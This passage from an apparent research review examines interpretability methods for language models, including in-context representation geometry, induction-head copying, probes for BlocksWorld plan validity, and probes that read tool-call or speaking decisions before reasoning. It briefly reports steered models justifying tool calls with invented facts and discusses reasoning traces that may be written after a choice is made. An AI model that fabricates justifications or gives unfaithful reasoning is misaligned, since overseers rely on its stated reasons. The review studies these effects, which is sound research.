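$$E = \sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}} \|\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j\|^2$$

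For example, four words in a line, apple–car–bird–water, could each have a single number instead of a vector. If the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the energy is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, counting each neighboring pair once. If car and bird swap numbers, the energy is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9.

Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid next words. As the walk got longer, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. They inferred that the model first learns the structure of the grid and then uses it to predict the next word.

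They also considered whether the model merely copies neighbours from earlier in the walk. They calculated how well a perfect copier would do if it needed to see a word once or twice. On a grid of 25 words, their formulas give a score of 0.87 after 50 words if one sighting is enough, and 0.60 if it takes two. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve, rising slowly at first and then quickly. This rules out a perfect copier, but a copier that gradually becomes more reliable as it sees more examples could still produce such a curve.

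In a variant of the experiment, Park and colleagues placed the seven days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, so the walk did not follow the calendar order. The calendar order remained in the first two principal components, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough text, Llama still predicted valid steps on the new ring. It had evidently added a new structure without erasing the old one, and QwQ-32B may do the same with "attack".

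In a preliminary test of whether the model uses the grid, Park and colleagues changed the last word's coordinates on the first two principal components to those of another word. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without the change and 17% with a random vector. On the grid, the figures were 57%, 17% and 16%. Adding a third component raised the success rates to 77% and 68%. These components affect predictions, but a copying mechanism could still be responsible, because a vector moved towards "sand" might cause later layers to look up what followed "sand" earlier in the walk.

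### Copying as an explanation

Arditi (2026) reproduced the grid in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* and proposed that it is a by-product of copying. Ransome (2026) also reproduced it in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* and tried to reconcile the two accounts.

The copying mechanism consists of attention heads working together. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described heads that complete a repeated sequence: if B followed A earlier, they predict B when A comes up again. This takes two kinds of head:

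1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the hidden state of the next one. In "apple bird", the state for "bird" then records that "apple" came before it.
2. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head searches for earlier positions that record "apple" as their predecessor. It finds "bird" and makes that word more likely as the next token.

Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours on the grid, so any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk is a valid next step from "apple". Once several different words have followed it, the model can spread its prediction over them without representing the whole grid.

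Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero. He ranked Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each of the two patterns on random repeated sequences.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy after a long walk | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not reported |
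| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Both kinds of head matter for accuracy, but only the previous-token heads seem necessary for the grid. Without the top induction heads, the grid remains but accuracy falls sharply, so a grid doesn't guarantee good predictions. The results don't fully establish that copying explains everything, because even the most damaged model scores above the roughly 0.20 expected from guessing evenly among the 16 words. Its remaining ability could come from weaker copying heads or from another mechanism.

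Arditi's explanation for the grid is that previous-token heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it. Averaged over many mentions, the word's vector becomes its own vector plus an average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\mathbf{v}_w' = \mathbf{v}_w + \frac{\mathbf{v}_{n_1} + \dots + \mathbf{v}_{n_k}}{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_w$ is the original vector of word $w$, and $n_1$ to $n_k$ are its $k$ neighbours. If the four words in the earlier line apple–car–bird–water start with vectors at right angles to one another, every pair has a cosine of 0.

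| Word | Before mixing | Neighbours | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0, 0, 0) | car | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| car | (0, 1, 0, 0) | apple, bird | (½, 1, ½, 0) |
| bird | (0, 0, 1, 0) | car, water | (0, ½, 1, ½) |
| water | (0, 0, 0, 1) | bird | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

After mixing, the cosine is 0.87 between apple and car, 0.67 between car and bird, 0.29 between apple and bird, and 0 between apple and water. The vectors now reflect distance along the line, although nothing has represented the line as a whole. When Arditi applied one such step to random vectors for the 16 words, a PCA plot showed a clear grid. Single hidden states in Llama are also consistent with mixing. For instance, states for "math" directly after "plane" tend to lie between the averages for the two words.

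Arditi names several limitations. A real attention head transforms the vectors it copies, and the model repeats such steps over many heads and layers, with other computations in between. The timing is the hardest part to explain. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, so mixing alone should produce the grid early, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Also, copying word pairs is enough to predict well in this task, which may not be true of harder tasks.

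### Evidence for more than copying

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B uses both copying and a representation of the whole structure. They interleaved stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring. When both graphs used the same 16 words in equal proportion, PCA recovered both structures in orthogonal directions. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two.

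Neighbour mixing can also separate two structures, which weakens that argument. For example, the first graph might link apple with bird and milk with sand, and the second might link apple with milk and bird with sand. If we again start with four vectors at right angles, add to each the average of its two neighbours, and subtract the overall mean, apple becomes (½, 0, 0, −½), bird (0, ½, −½, 0), milk (0, −½, ½, 0) and sand (−½, 0, 0, ½).

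| Direction | apple | bird | milk | sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Each direction groups the words as the corresponding graph does. The two directions are at right angles, although a single mixing step produced both. A grid and a ring of 16 words make a less tidy example, but running the same step on them would show how much separation to expect from mixing alone.

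Kowalyshyn and colleagues also took two texts, one from each graph, that ended with the same word, and replaced the last hidden state in one with the last hidden state from the other. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for one graph's neighbours, even for links that never occurred in the text receiving the new state. But those links may have occurred in the text that supplied it, and by layer 30 of 32 a hidden state already contains most of the next-word prediction. The replacement could therefore have carried over an answer that the model had copied from the supplying text. A stricter test would use links that are missing from both texts.

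Their steering result is harder to attribute to copying. They averaged the difference between grid and ring states over one set of texts and added it to the states for new ring texts, which moved predictions 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of equal length and a vector computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Links the model hadn't seen were much harder to steer, which suggests that copying still explains part of the effect.

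### A structure that the model struggles to use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use such a structure for anything besides continuing the walk. They call a representation inert in a given context if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response.

In Lepori and colleagues' first experiment, three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B had to name a valid next step in a walk. The walk appeared either at the start of the model's own answer, for the model to continue, or in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The models did well in the first case and struggled in the second, even though their vectors mirrored the structure about equally well in both. Copying could plausibly explain the difference, though the paper doesn't test this.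 When the walk's last word is also the latest token, an induction head can directly look up which words followed it earlier. Formatting tokens after the walk interrupt this lookup.

The second experiment required the model to use the grid's structure. After a walk on a grid, the model saw pairs of words that followed a rule such as "two steps down", and then had to apply the rule to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, the open models reached about 40% accuracy for rules of one or two steps. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would score 33%. When Lepori and colleagues instead listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75%, so applying the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The vectors for words in the example pairs also matched the grid less closely than the vectors for the same words in the walk.

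Some of the reasoning models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had partial success when the words lay on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost perfect when the prompt described the grid. Limiting Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but removing Flash's reasoning sometimes raised its accuracy considerably. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

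This means that QwQ-32B's convergent vectors for "attack" and "illuminate" could be readable and still contribute little to planning. The comparison is limited because QwQ-32B plans within one continuous text and can write down what it has worked out, unlike a model that must answer at once. Finding out whether the vectors affect planning requires changing them and observing the resulting plans.

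### How far the objection reaches the puzzle

Nobody has published a test of the copying explanation on the renamed puzzle, so we can only infer whether it holds there from the prompts and the published curves.

Neighbour mixing in its simplest form can't explain convergence across namings. On the grid, the vectors for "apple" and "bird" become alike because the two words occur next to each other. But "attack" and "illuminate" never occur in the same trace, and they have different neighbours. The renamed words near "attack" are "province", "planet" and "pain", while those near "illuminate" include "essence" and "aura". If these neighbours have unrelated vectors, mixing them in won't make "attack" and "illuminate" more alike.

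But much of the text doesn't change with the naming. Words such as "block", "from" and "action" stay the same, as do the sentence patterns and the order in which moves can occur. Centring removes whatever these contribute equally to all four actions, which leaves contributions that differ from one action to another. Two regularities are enough to identify every action:

- Pick up and put down involve one block, and stack and unstack involve two.
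- The hand starts empty and holds one block at a time, so every legal plan alternates between taking a block and releasing it. Pick up and unstack come at odd steps, and put down and stack at even steps.

| | Odd step | Even step |
|---|---|---|
| One block | pick up | put down |
| Two blocks | unstack | stack |

Suppose a centred vector contains only these two features, with one coordinate for the number of blocks and one for the kind of step. If the first coordinate is twice as large as the second, picking up is (2, 1), putting down is (2, −1), unstacking is (−2, 1) and stacking is (−2, −1). These vectors are the same in every naming, so the similarity between namings is perfect even though the vectors contain no information about towers, clear blocks or the table. Stacking and unstacking have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and negative cosines with the other two actions. Kharlapenko and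 colleagues likewise report that the vectors for stacking and unstacking are closer to each other than to the rest.

A model could learn both regularities from text alone. The second block hasn't appeared when the model reaches "overcome", but earlier uses of the word make that block predictable. The kind of step may also be clear from the token before the name, which Kharlapenko and colleagues include in their average. If the moves in a trace are numbered, that token or one close to it can show whether the step is odd or even.

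This explanation also fits the late timing of the change, which is a problem for neighbour mixing on the grid. During exploration, "attack" occurs in varied sentences about conditions and effects. Once the model starts building chains, "attack", "illuminate" and "pick up" all occur more often in regular lists of moves, so the vectors would converge at about that time. They would also converge in a base model that reads the same text, in a weak model whose plans fail, and in the plain puzzle.

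However, an action's role and its pattern of use partly overlap. Taking and releasing alternate because of the rules, so a vector that encodes the alternation encodes part of the role. The stronger, disputed claim is that the vector also represents what the action requires and what it changes, for instance that only a clear block can be picked up. The curves are compatible with this claim, but they would probably look much the same if the vectors encoded only the two regularities.

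### Controls that would separate the explanations

The following controls are also proposals, and their predictions follow from the reasoning above. Researchers could run most of these controls on finished or edited traces, because the base model's vectors converge even when it only reads a trace.

The easiest test to run needs no language model. It would assign a random vector to each distinct token in the real traces, mix the vector at each position with those of the few tokens before it, and compute the in-naming vectors and similarity curves as usual. Renamed words would get unrelated vectors, so any similarity between namings would have to come from the words and numbers they share. If the resulting curve also rises until token 7,000, then the text alone can explain at least part of the published rise. A flat curve would rule out only the simplest kind of mixing as an explanation, because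 real models can also pick up patterns that span many tokens.

A second control gives every action the same neighbouring words at every timestamp. The experimenter pauses the trace at each timestamp, inserts a fixed sentence such as "The next word is attack", and reads the hidden state only in that sentence. If the namings still converge, the cause must lie further back in the text.

Other controls change one regularity at a time:

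| Change | If patterns of use explain the similarity | If conditions and effects explain it |
|---|---|---|
| In half the namings, "attack A" becomes "attack A from the table" and the other actions get new patterns too | Similarity falls between the two halves | Similarity stays about the same |
| The prompt omits the rules, and the trace contains only lists of moves | Vectors still converge | Vectors converge much less |
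| A second puzzle keeps the sentence patterns and the alternation but changes what each action requires and does | Vectors match those from BlocksWorld | Vectors differ from those for BlocksWorld |

The second row needs careful interpretation because a model might reconstruct some of the rules from many correct plans. The third row is the most direct test because it changes only what the actions mean, not the form of the text.

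One could also repeat Arditi's ablation by switching off previous-token heads while running QwQ-32B on a finished trace. The text would stay the same, so only the model's processing of it would change. If convergence disappeared, that would show these heads are necessary for it. It wouldn't be enough to show that the vectors are a by-product, because working out roles also requires information about which words occur together.

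In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the walk moves between hidden nodes, and the model sees only one of several words that belong to the current node. The five-token test sequences contain no four-token sequence that occurs earlier in the text. Word pairs might still recur, so copying is harder but not ruled out. A similar design for the puzzle could give each action two names and allow each name only in certain sentences. For example, "attack" could occur only in the rules and "strike" only in plans, with the prompt stating that they are the same action. If their vectors converge, shared sentence patterns are unlikely to be the cause.

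The existing data may already be enough to test whether the vectors reflect more than the number of blocks a predicate takes. Three of the five predicates (on the table, clear and holding) take one block each, so that number can't distinguish them. Kharlapenko and colleagues average over predicates, but separate curves would show whether "planet", "province" and "pain" each approach their own counterparts in other namings. Word order would still need checking, because the prompt regularly lists "province" just before "planet", and the other namings keep that order.

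## Probes for valid actions and the state of the puzzle

A probe is applied to one mention of an action at a time, so with correctly labelled training examples it can learn to predict whether the hand may stack A on C at that point in the plan, and whether A is on C afterwards. An averaged vector for "overcome" can't show either, because it is the same for every mention.

The usual probe is a logistic regression:

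$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. Training finds the direction $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that best fit the labels. If $\mathbf{w} = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the hidden state (1.5, 1) scores 2, which gives a probability of 0.88.

The worked example from BlocksWorld, with C on A at the start, supplies labels like these:

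| Plan so far | Next action | Allowed? | A on C afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstack C from A, put down C | pick up A | Yes | No |
| unstack C from A, put down C | stack A on C | No, the hand is empty | – |
| unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A | stack A on C | Yes | Yes |

"Stack A on C" is forbidden in the second row and allowed in the third, so a probe that classifies both rows correctly must use information besides the words of the action.

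### Models trained to write plans

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained such probes on gemma2-9b-instruct, an open chat model they had first fine-tuned (trained further) to write plans. They used BlocksWorld with three to five blocks and a simplified version of Logistics, in which an airplane carries packages between cities. The training plans came from a conventional planner, random walks, or random walks that never return to an earlier state. In one variant, the model also wrote out the full state after every action. Without the written states, the models solved about 99% of new problems of the same size.

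The probing had five steps:

1. The model writes a plan for each of 166 test problems, and the researchers discard invalid plans.
2. They cut each plan off at a random step.
3. They append every conceivable next action, valid or not, one at a time.
4. They run the model on each version and average the hidden states over the tokens of the appended action, including its brackets.
5. At each layer, they train a probe on a random 80% of the examples and test it on the other 20%.

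With five blocks, there are 50 conceivable actions, of which at most five are valid. A probe that always answers "invalid" is therefore right at least 90% of the time. For this reason, Emami and colleagues report F1 instead of accuracy:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of accepted actions that are valid, and recall is the share of valid actions that the probe accepts. The probe that always answers "invalid" gets an F1 of 0. A probe that accepts four of the five valid actions and one invalid action gets an F1 of 0.8, although its accuracy is 96%.

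Probes for action validity reached an F1 of about 1.0 from the middle layers upwards, in both domains and with every kind of training plan. Writing out the states made no significant difference. The hidden states at an action's tokens contain information about whether the action is allowed. The paper gives no scores for gemma2 before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of this information the fine-tuning added.

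The test problems also probably contained few states that were new to the models trained on random walks. Three to five blocks have 1,013 possible arrangements, counting those with a block in the hand, and the full random-walk data had 1,013 different goals. These models could therefore have memorised which moves each state allows.

### Which predicates the probes could read

Emami and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each statement about the state, such as "A is on C", to predict whether the statement is true after the appended action. The probe for "the hand is empty" scored perfectly, but the probes for one block being on another did poorly. In Logistics, the probes for a package's location did worst. They note that probes for statements about fewer objects scored higher, and suggest that the balance of true and false labels may explain this.

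The perfect score has a simpler explanation. The hand is always empty after putting down or stacking, and never after picking up or unstacking. Because the probe reads the tokens of that action, it can predict whether the hand is empty from the action word alone. Whether A is on C, however, usually depends on earlier steps.

The low scores for "on" are hard to interpret. Each plan apparently provided only one example for each predicate probe, which leaves about 33 examples for testing. A is on C in roughly 15% of the arrangements of five blocks, so a test set would contain about five positive cases. The model might also store the fact at the tokens of an earlier "stack A on C" and retrieve it only when needed. A probe at the latest action would then miss it.

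### Hidden states compared with behaviour

Emami and colleagues compared the probes with the probabilities that the models gave to the same actions. They counted how often every valid action ranked above every invalid one. These are the results for the models that didn't write out states:

| Training plans | BlocksWorld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 33% |
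| Conventional planner | 9% | 4% |

The probes scored about 1.0 for all six kinds of model, so a model can represent validity without ranking actions by it. This makes sense for the models trained on the planner's solutions, which learned to give nearly all the probability to one good action, leaving other valid actions as unlikely as invalid ones. The result also counts against the idea that the probes merely detect how improbable an action is under the model, since in these models that would not separate the other valid actions from invalid ones.

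However, the ranking test is much stricter than F1. With three valid and 15 invalid actions, a model must order 45 pairs correctly to pass. If it gets each pair right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes in 10% of cases. Using one score for both the probes and the probabilities would show the real size of the gap.

The gap between probe accuracy and planning success was wider on puzzles with six to ten blocks. The models trained on plain random walks reached none of the goals, but probes could still read well from their hidden states whether an action was valid. The plans these models were trained on had at most five steps, so they may have failed because the new puzzles needed longer plans. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use the representations when they plan.

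### From plans to reasoning traces

These models all wrote a list of actions in a fixed notation, sometimes with the states in between, rather than free reasoning. Every listed action takes place, so a short program can work out the state after each step and label the examples.

A reasoning trace has no single current state, because the model also tries out moves that it later drops. Whoever labels these moves has to decide whether the label describes the hypothetical state or the real one. The plans near the end of a trace are the most similar to the fine-tuned models' output. One could train a validity probe on these plans and apply it to the earlier exploration, to see whether it scores moves as invalid before the model rejects them in writing. QwQ-32B also wasn't fine-tuned on thousands of such plans, and it has to get the meaning of "attack" from the prompt. High scores for gemma2 therefore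 make a similar result in QwQ-32B plausible but don't establish it.

Labels can also be taken from the written reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this for a bracket-matching task, with probes that predict the number of open brackets from the hidden state at the end of each step. This is practical, but a probe may succeed only because the step has stated that number.

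### A map of the grid before and after reasoning

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did include free reasoning, but on a different task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids with walls towards a goal. It saw the whole grid as text and reasoned before every move. The researchers read its hidden states at three formatting tokens just before the reasoning and three just after it.

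Arghal and colleagues' map probe received the hidden state and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe labelled 75.7% of the cells correctly and a linear one 39.1%. They conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because the linear probe adds separate contributions from the hidden state and the coordinates. A change in the hidden state raises or lowers the score for "goal" equally in all cells, so the probe can't shift its predicted goal location when the grid changes. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

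Much of the 75.7% accuracy may also come from the coordinates. In the example grids, the outermost cells are all walls, which would be 40 of the 121 cells. If 60% of the inner cells are open, labelling the outermost cells as walls and all the inner ones as open would give 73% accuracy without any hidden state. The results for the positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence, since these vary between grids. Even on 15 × 15 grids, the probe's best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, while always guessing the centre would be off by an average of about six and a half steps if positions were evenly spread.

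Reasoning changed what the probes could read:

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cells labelled correctly | 75% | 60% |
| Next move predicted correctly | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Average error in the distance to the goal, nonlinear probe | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |

Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next ten moves at once from the model's hidden states. It predicted the first four moves better with hidden states from after reasoning. From five moves on, it did better with those from before reasoning, when it got 7.3% of five-move sequences entirely correct. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider surroundings to the next move.

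The paper compares these figures with random guessing, which gets five moves right 0.1% of the time. But routes often go straight. If each move repeated the previous one 70% of the time, guessing the same direction for all five moves would be right in 6% of cases, so the 7.3% is weak evidence of a five-step plan.

The drop in map accuracy doesn't show that the model has lost the map either. According to the same paper, GPT-OSS-20B's move is almost certain after reasoning, yet the decoder predicted only two thirds of these moves correctly. A probe could likewise fail to detect a map that the model still represents. The tokens after the reasoning are also further from the grid in the text, and replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length would show how much this distance matters.

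On the decoded maps, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, which could mean that the agent was acting on an inaccurate map. However, moving the goal a cell or two at random would also make some wrong moves optimal on the decoded map, and the paper doesn't report how many. Patching hidden states at a single layer changed the chosen move in none of 456 runs, while patching all layers at once always changed it.

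### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe's good score may reflect its training more than the model's representations. Hidden states carry so much information about the text that a powerful enough probe could compute the answer by combining information that the model never combined.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random but fixed label and trained the same probe to predict it. Nothing about language helps with this control task, so the probe has to memorise which label belongs to which word. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity. They tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, on the older language model ELMo:

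| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe performed barely better on the real task but memorised far more. The map probe in the grid study was similar in size, with 1,024 hidden units.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, so it is a poor stand-in for a real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. That success depends partly on the hidden states, which make words easy to identify.

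A control is more useful when it targets a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used probes to predict whether patching a hidden state into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with hidden states from early positions, so a probe could learn only the position. To control for this, they shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.552, compared with 0.836 for the real probes.

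A control task for BlocksWorld could shuffle the validity labels among all occurrences of each action, such as "stack A on C". A probe trained on these labels could still learn how often each action is allowed, but not when. Neither Emami and colleagues nor Arghal and colleagues report a control task. Arghal and colleagues did vary the size of their move decoder and found that a larger one wasn't consistently better. They take this as evidence that the decoder doesn't solve the grids itself, but a larger decoder may also fail to improve because it overfits the 3,000 training routes.

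### Comparing the probe with the text

A text-only baseline is a classifier that gets the words but no hidden states. It has to be simple, because the text of a plan always determines the state of the puzzle, and a planning program could compute that state perfectly. Comparing the probe with this baseline shows whether the answer is easier to find in the model's hidden states than in the words.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang et al., 2026) makes this comparison for types of reasoning step, such as recalling a formula or making a deduction. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter et al., 2026) makes the same comparison for whether a trace ends in a correct answer.

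| Study and model | Text only, AUROC | Hidden states, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Jeong and colleagues, Gemma4-31B | 0.802 | 0.899 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Eleven simple features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, predict almost as well as the probe, which scored 0.81. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that the probe should beat these features by at least 0.05, and it fell short in both models.

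The baseline must also receive the same text as the model. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes outperformed a text classifier slightly before reasoning and substantially afterwards. The classifier received only the prompt, so the probes' lead after reasoning could come from words in the reasoning.

Neither the BlocksWorld study nor the grid study reports a text-only baseline. The name of the last action would be enough to predict perfectly whether the hand is empty, but not which actions are valid. Suppose the hand has just picked up A and the other four blocks form two towers. Accepting "put down A" and stacking A on any of the other four blocks gives an F1 of 0.75. When the hand is empty, the last action's name is much less informative, so this shortcut alone can't explain the near-perfect validity scores.

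### Keeping each problem on one side

The test examples also have to be independent of the training examples. A five-block problem in the BlocksWorld study produces 50 examples with the same start, goal and unfinished plan. If a random split puts 40 of them in the training set, the probe can learn to recognise that specific situation and associate it with an empty hand. It can then correctly classify every "put down" and "stack" among the other ten as invalid, even if the model has no general representation of an empty hand.

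Mehrafarin and Konstas avoid this by keeping everything from one question in either the training set or the test set, as do Subhnil and colleagues. Emami and colleagues describe their 80/20 split only as random. Arghal and colleagues used separate routes to train and test their move decoder, but don't say whether a training route and a test route could come from the same grid. For the renamed puzzles, the split should also keep each naming in only one of the two sets.

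## Reading a coming action or answer before it is written

A probe at the tokens of "stack A on C" reads a move that is already in the text. Some researchers try to read a choice before the model has written anything about it. If they succeed, the reasoning trace may matter less than it appears to, because the model could have chosen first and written the reasons afterwards.

### Tool calls before the first reasoning token

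In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for early choices in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of tools, such as a function that sets a speaker's volume, and then either called a tool or replied in words. The requests came from two benchmarks. One, When2Call, includes requests that lack necessary information or that no listed tool can fulfil. The other, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), combines a set of requests that the tools fit with a set that they don't.

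The researchers trained a logistic regression probe to predict from a single hidden state whether the model would call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 for three of the four model-benchmark pairs. AUROC fell at a point about 5% of the way through the trace, but was close to 1 by the end. The early probe's prediction matched that of the probe at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases.

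These scores show that the outcome can be predicted before the reasoning starts, but not that the model has already chosen. The prompt determines whether a suitable tool exists, and some When2Call prompts may list no tools at all. In the BFCL set, requests with and without a suitable tool come from different collections, so a probe could do well by recognising the collection. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so it's unclear how much of the score comes from these clues.

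They also steered the models. The steering vector is the average hidden state before reasoning in cases that ended in a tool call, minus the average in cases that didn't:

$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{tool}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no tool}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative one pushes it away. The abstract says that steering flipped 7–79% of decisions. At the strongest setting with reasoning switched on, the results range from 11% to 79%, with 100 cases for each figure:

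| Model and benchmark | Flipped to a tool call | Flipped to no tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect isn't due to disturbance alone. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play music, but with steering it reasons that the user must want to set the volume, and sets it to 100. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, its reasoning usually justified the call with invented facts or default values, according to two language model judges.

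The experiment shows that the vector influences tool calls, but not when the model decides. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from states before reasoning but added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so it could have changed the reasoning one token at a time. Consistent with this, steering at the strongest setting flipped 26–62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on and 18–29% with it off. If the vector acted only on a choice made beforehand, reasoning shouldn't make it more effective. Adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt would test this more directly.

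### A decision that becomes readable late

*Why2Speak* examines a choice that is harder to predict from the prompt. Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. A probe trained to predict its decision gave these results:

| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The prompt text, without hidden states | 0.631 |
| The hidden state before reasoning | 0.664 |
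| Hidden states at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning | 0.64–0.68 |
| The hidden state at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

Until at least three quarters of the way through, the probe does no better than the text classifier, within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that the decision forms late. This result depends partly on the material, which was short, reconstructed conversations. On complete conversations, they found a modest early signal beyond the text.

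They made their comparisons within groups of similar conversations because the full dataset mixes two sources. A probe trained on all of it could appear to read a decision when it was only telling the sources apart. The same problem could raise the scores on the BFCL tool-calling set, so the two studies may disagree less than the gap in their scores suggests. The tasks also differ, since a model may be able to determine immediately that no tool plays music but need to reason about whether a discussion would benefit from a correction.

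The earlier reasoning matters despite the late rise. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The first half evidently moves the model towards its eventual decision, although the probe can't read that decision at the halfway point. The model could have identified the relevant facts by then without having combined them. A probe for what the conversation needed, such as a definition or a factual correction, was most accurate before the reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.506 among five options, and fell to 0.335 by the end.

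Probes before, during and after reasoning therefore answer different questions:

| Position | What a good score can show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | The outcome is predictable from what the model has read | Clues in the prompt that a simple text classifier could also use |
| During reasoning | The outcome is predictable from the work so far | Conclusions already in the text, or words about to appear |
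| After reasoning | The hidden state carries the outcome | The trace has stated it, or the model is about to output it |

A version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers fine-tuned to give its decision without reasoning illustrates the last row. A probe on this version reached an AUROC of 0.997 at the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. The model was about to output a token for speaking or staying silent, so its hidden state had to encode that choice. The score of 0.976 at the end of the reasoning comes from a similar position. Neither score shows whether the model had reached its decision some time earlier or had only just computed it.

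### The word about to be written

The same ambiguity arises in the middle of a trace. Suppose a model is working out which of five people owns a boat and is about to write "It could be Ben". The hidden state just before "Ben" has to carry enough information to produce that name, whether or not the model will settle on Ben as its answer. A probe that reads "Ben" from that state may therefore have detected the model's decision or only the next word.

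Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separate the two by choosing positions where they differ. Their main task, DecisionDepth, uses artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Each candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its working and solved 98.7% of the puzzles. Han and colleagues kept the correct solutions and found the first mention of a wrong candidate in each, using it only if the model hadn't yet named the right one.

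They trained two probes of the same design on the same hidden states, taken at the token before that name. One predicted the candidate the model names next, and the other predicted the model's final answer. A probe that detects only the coming word should succeed at the first task and fail at the second.

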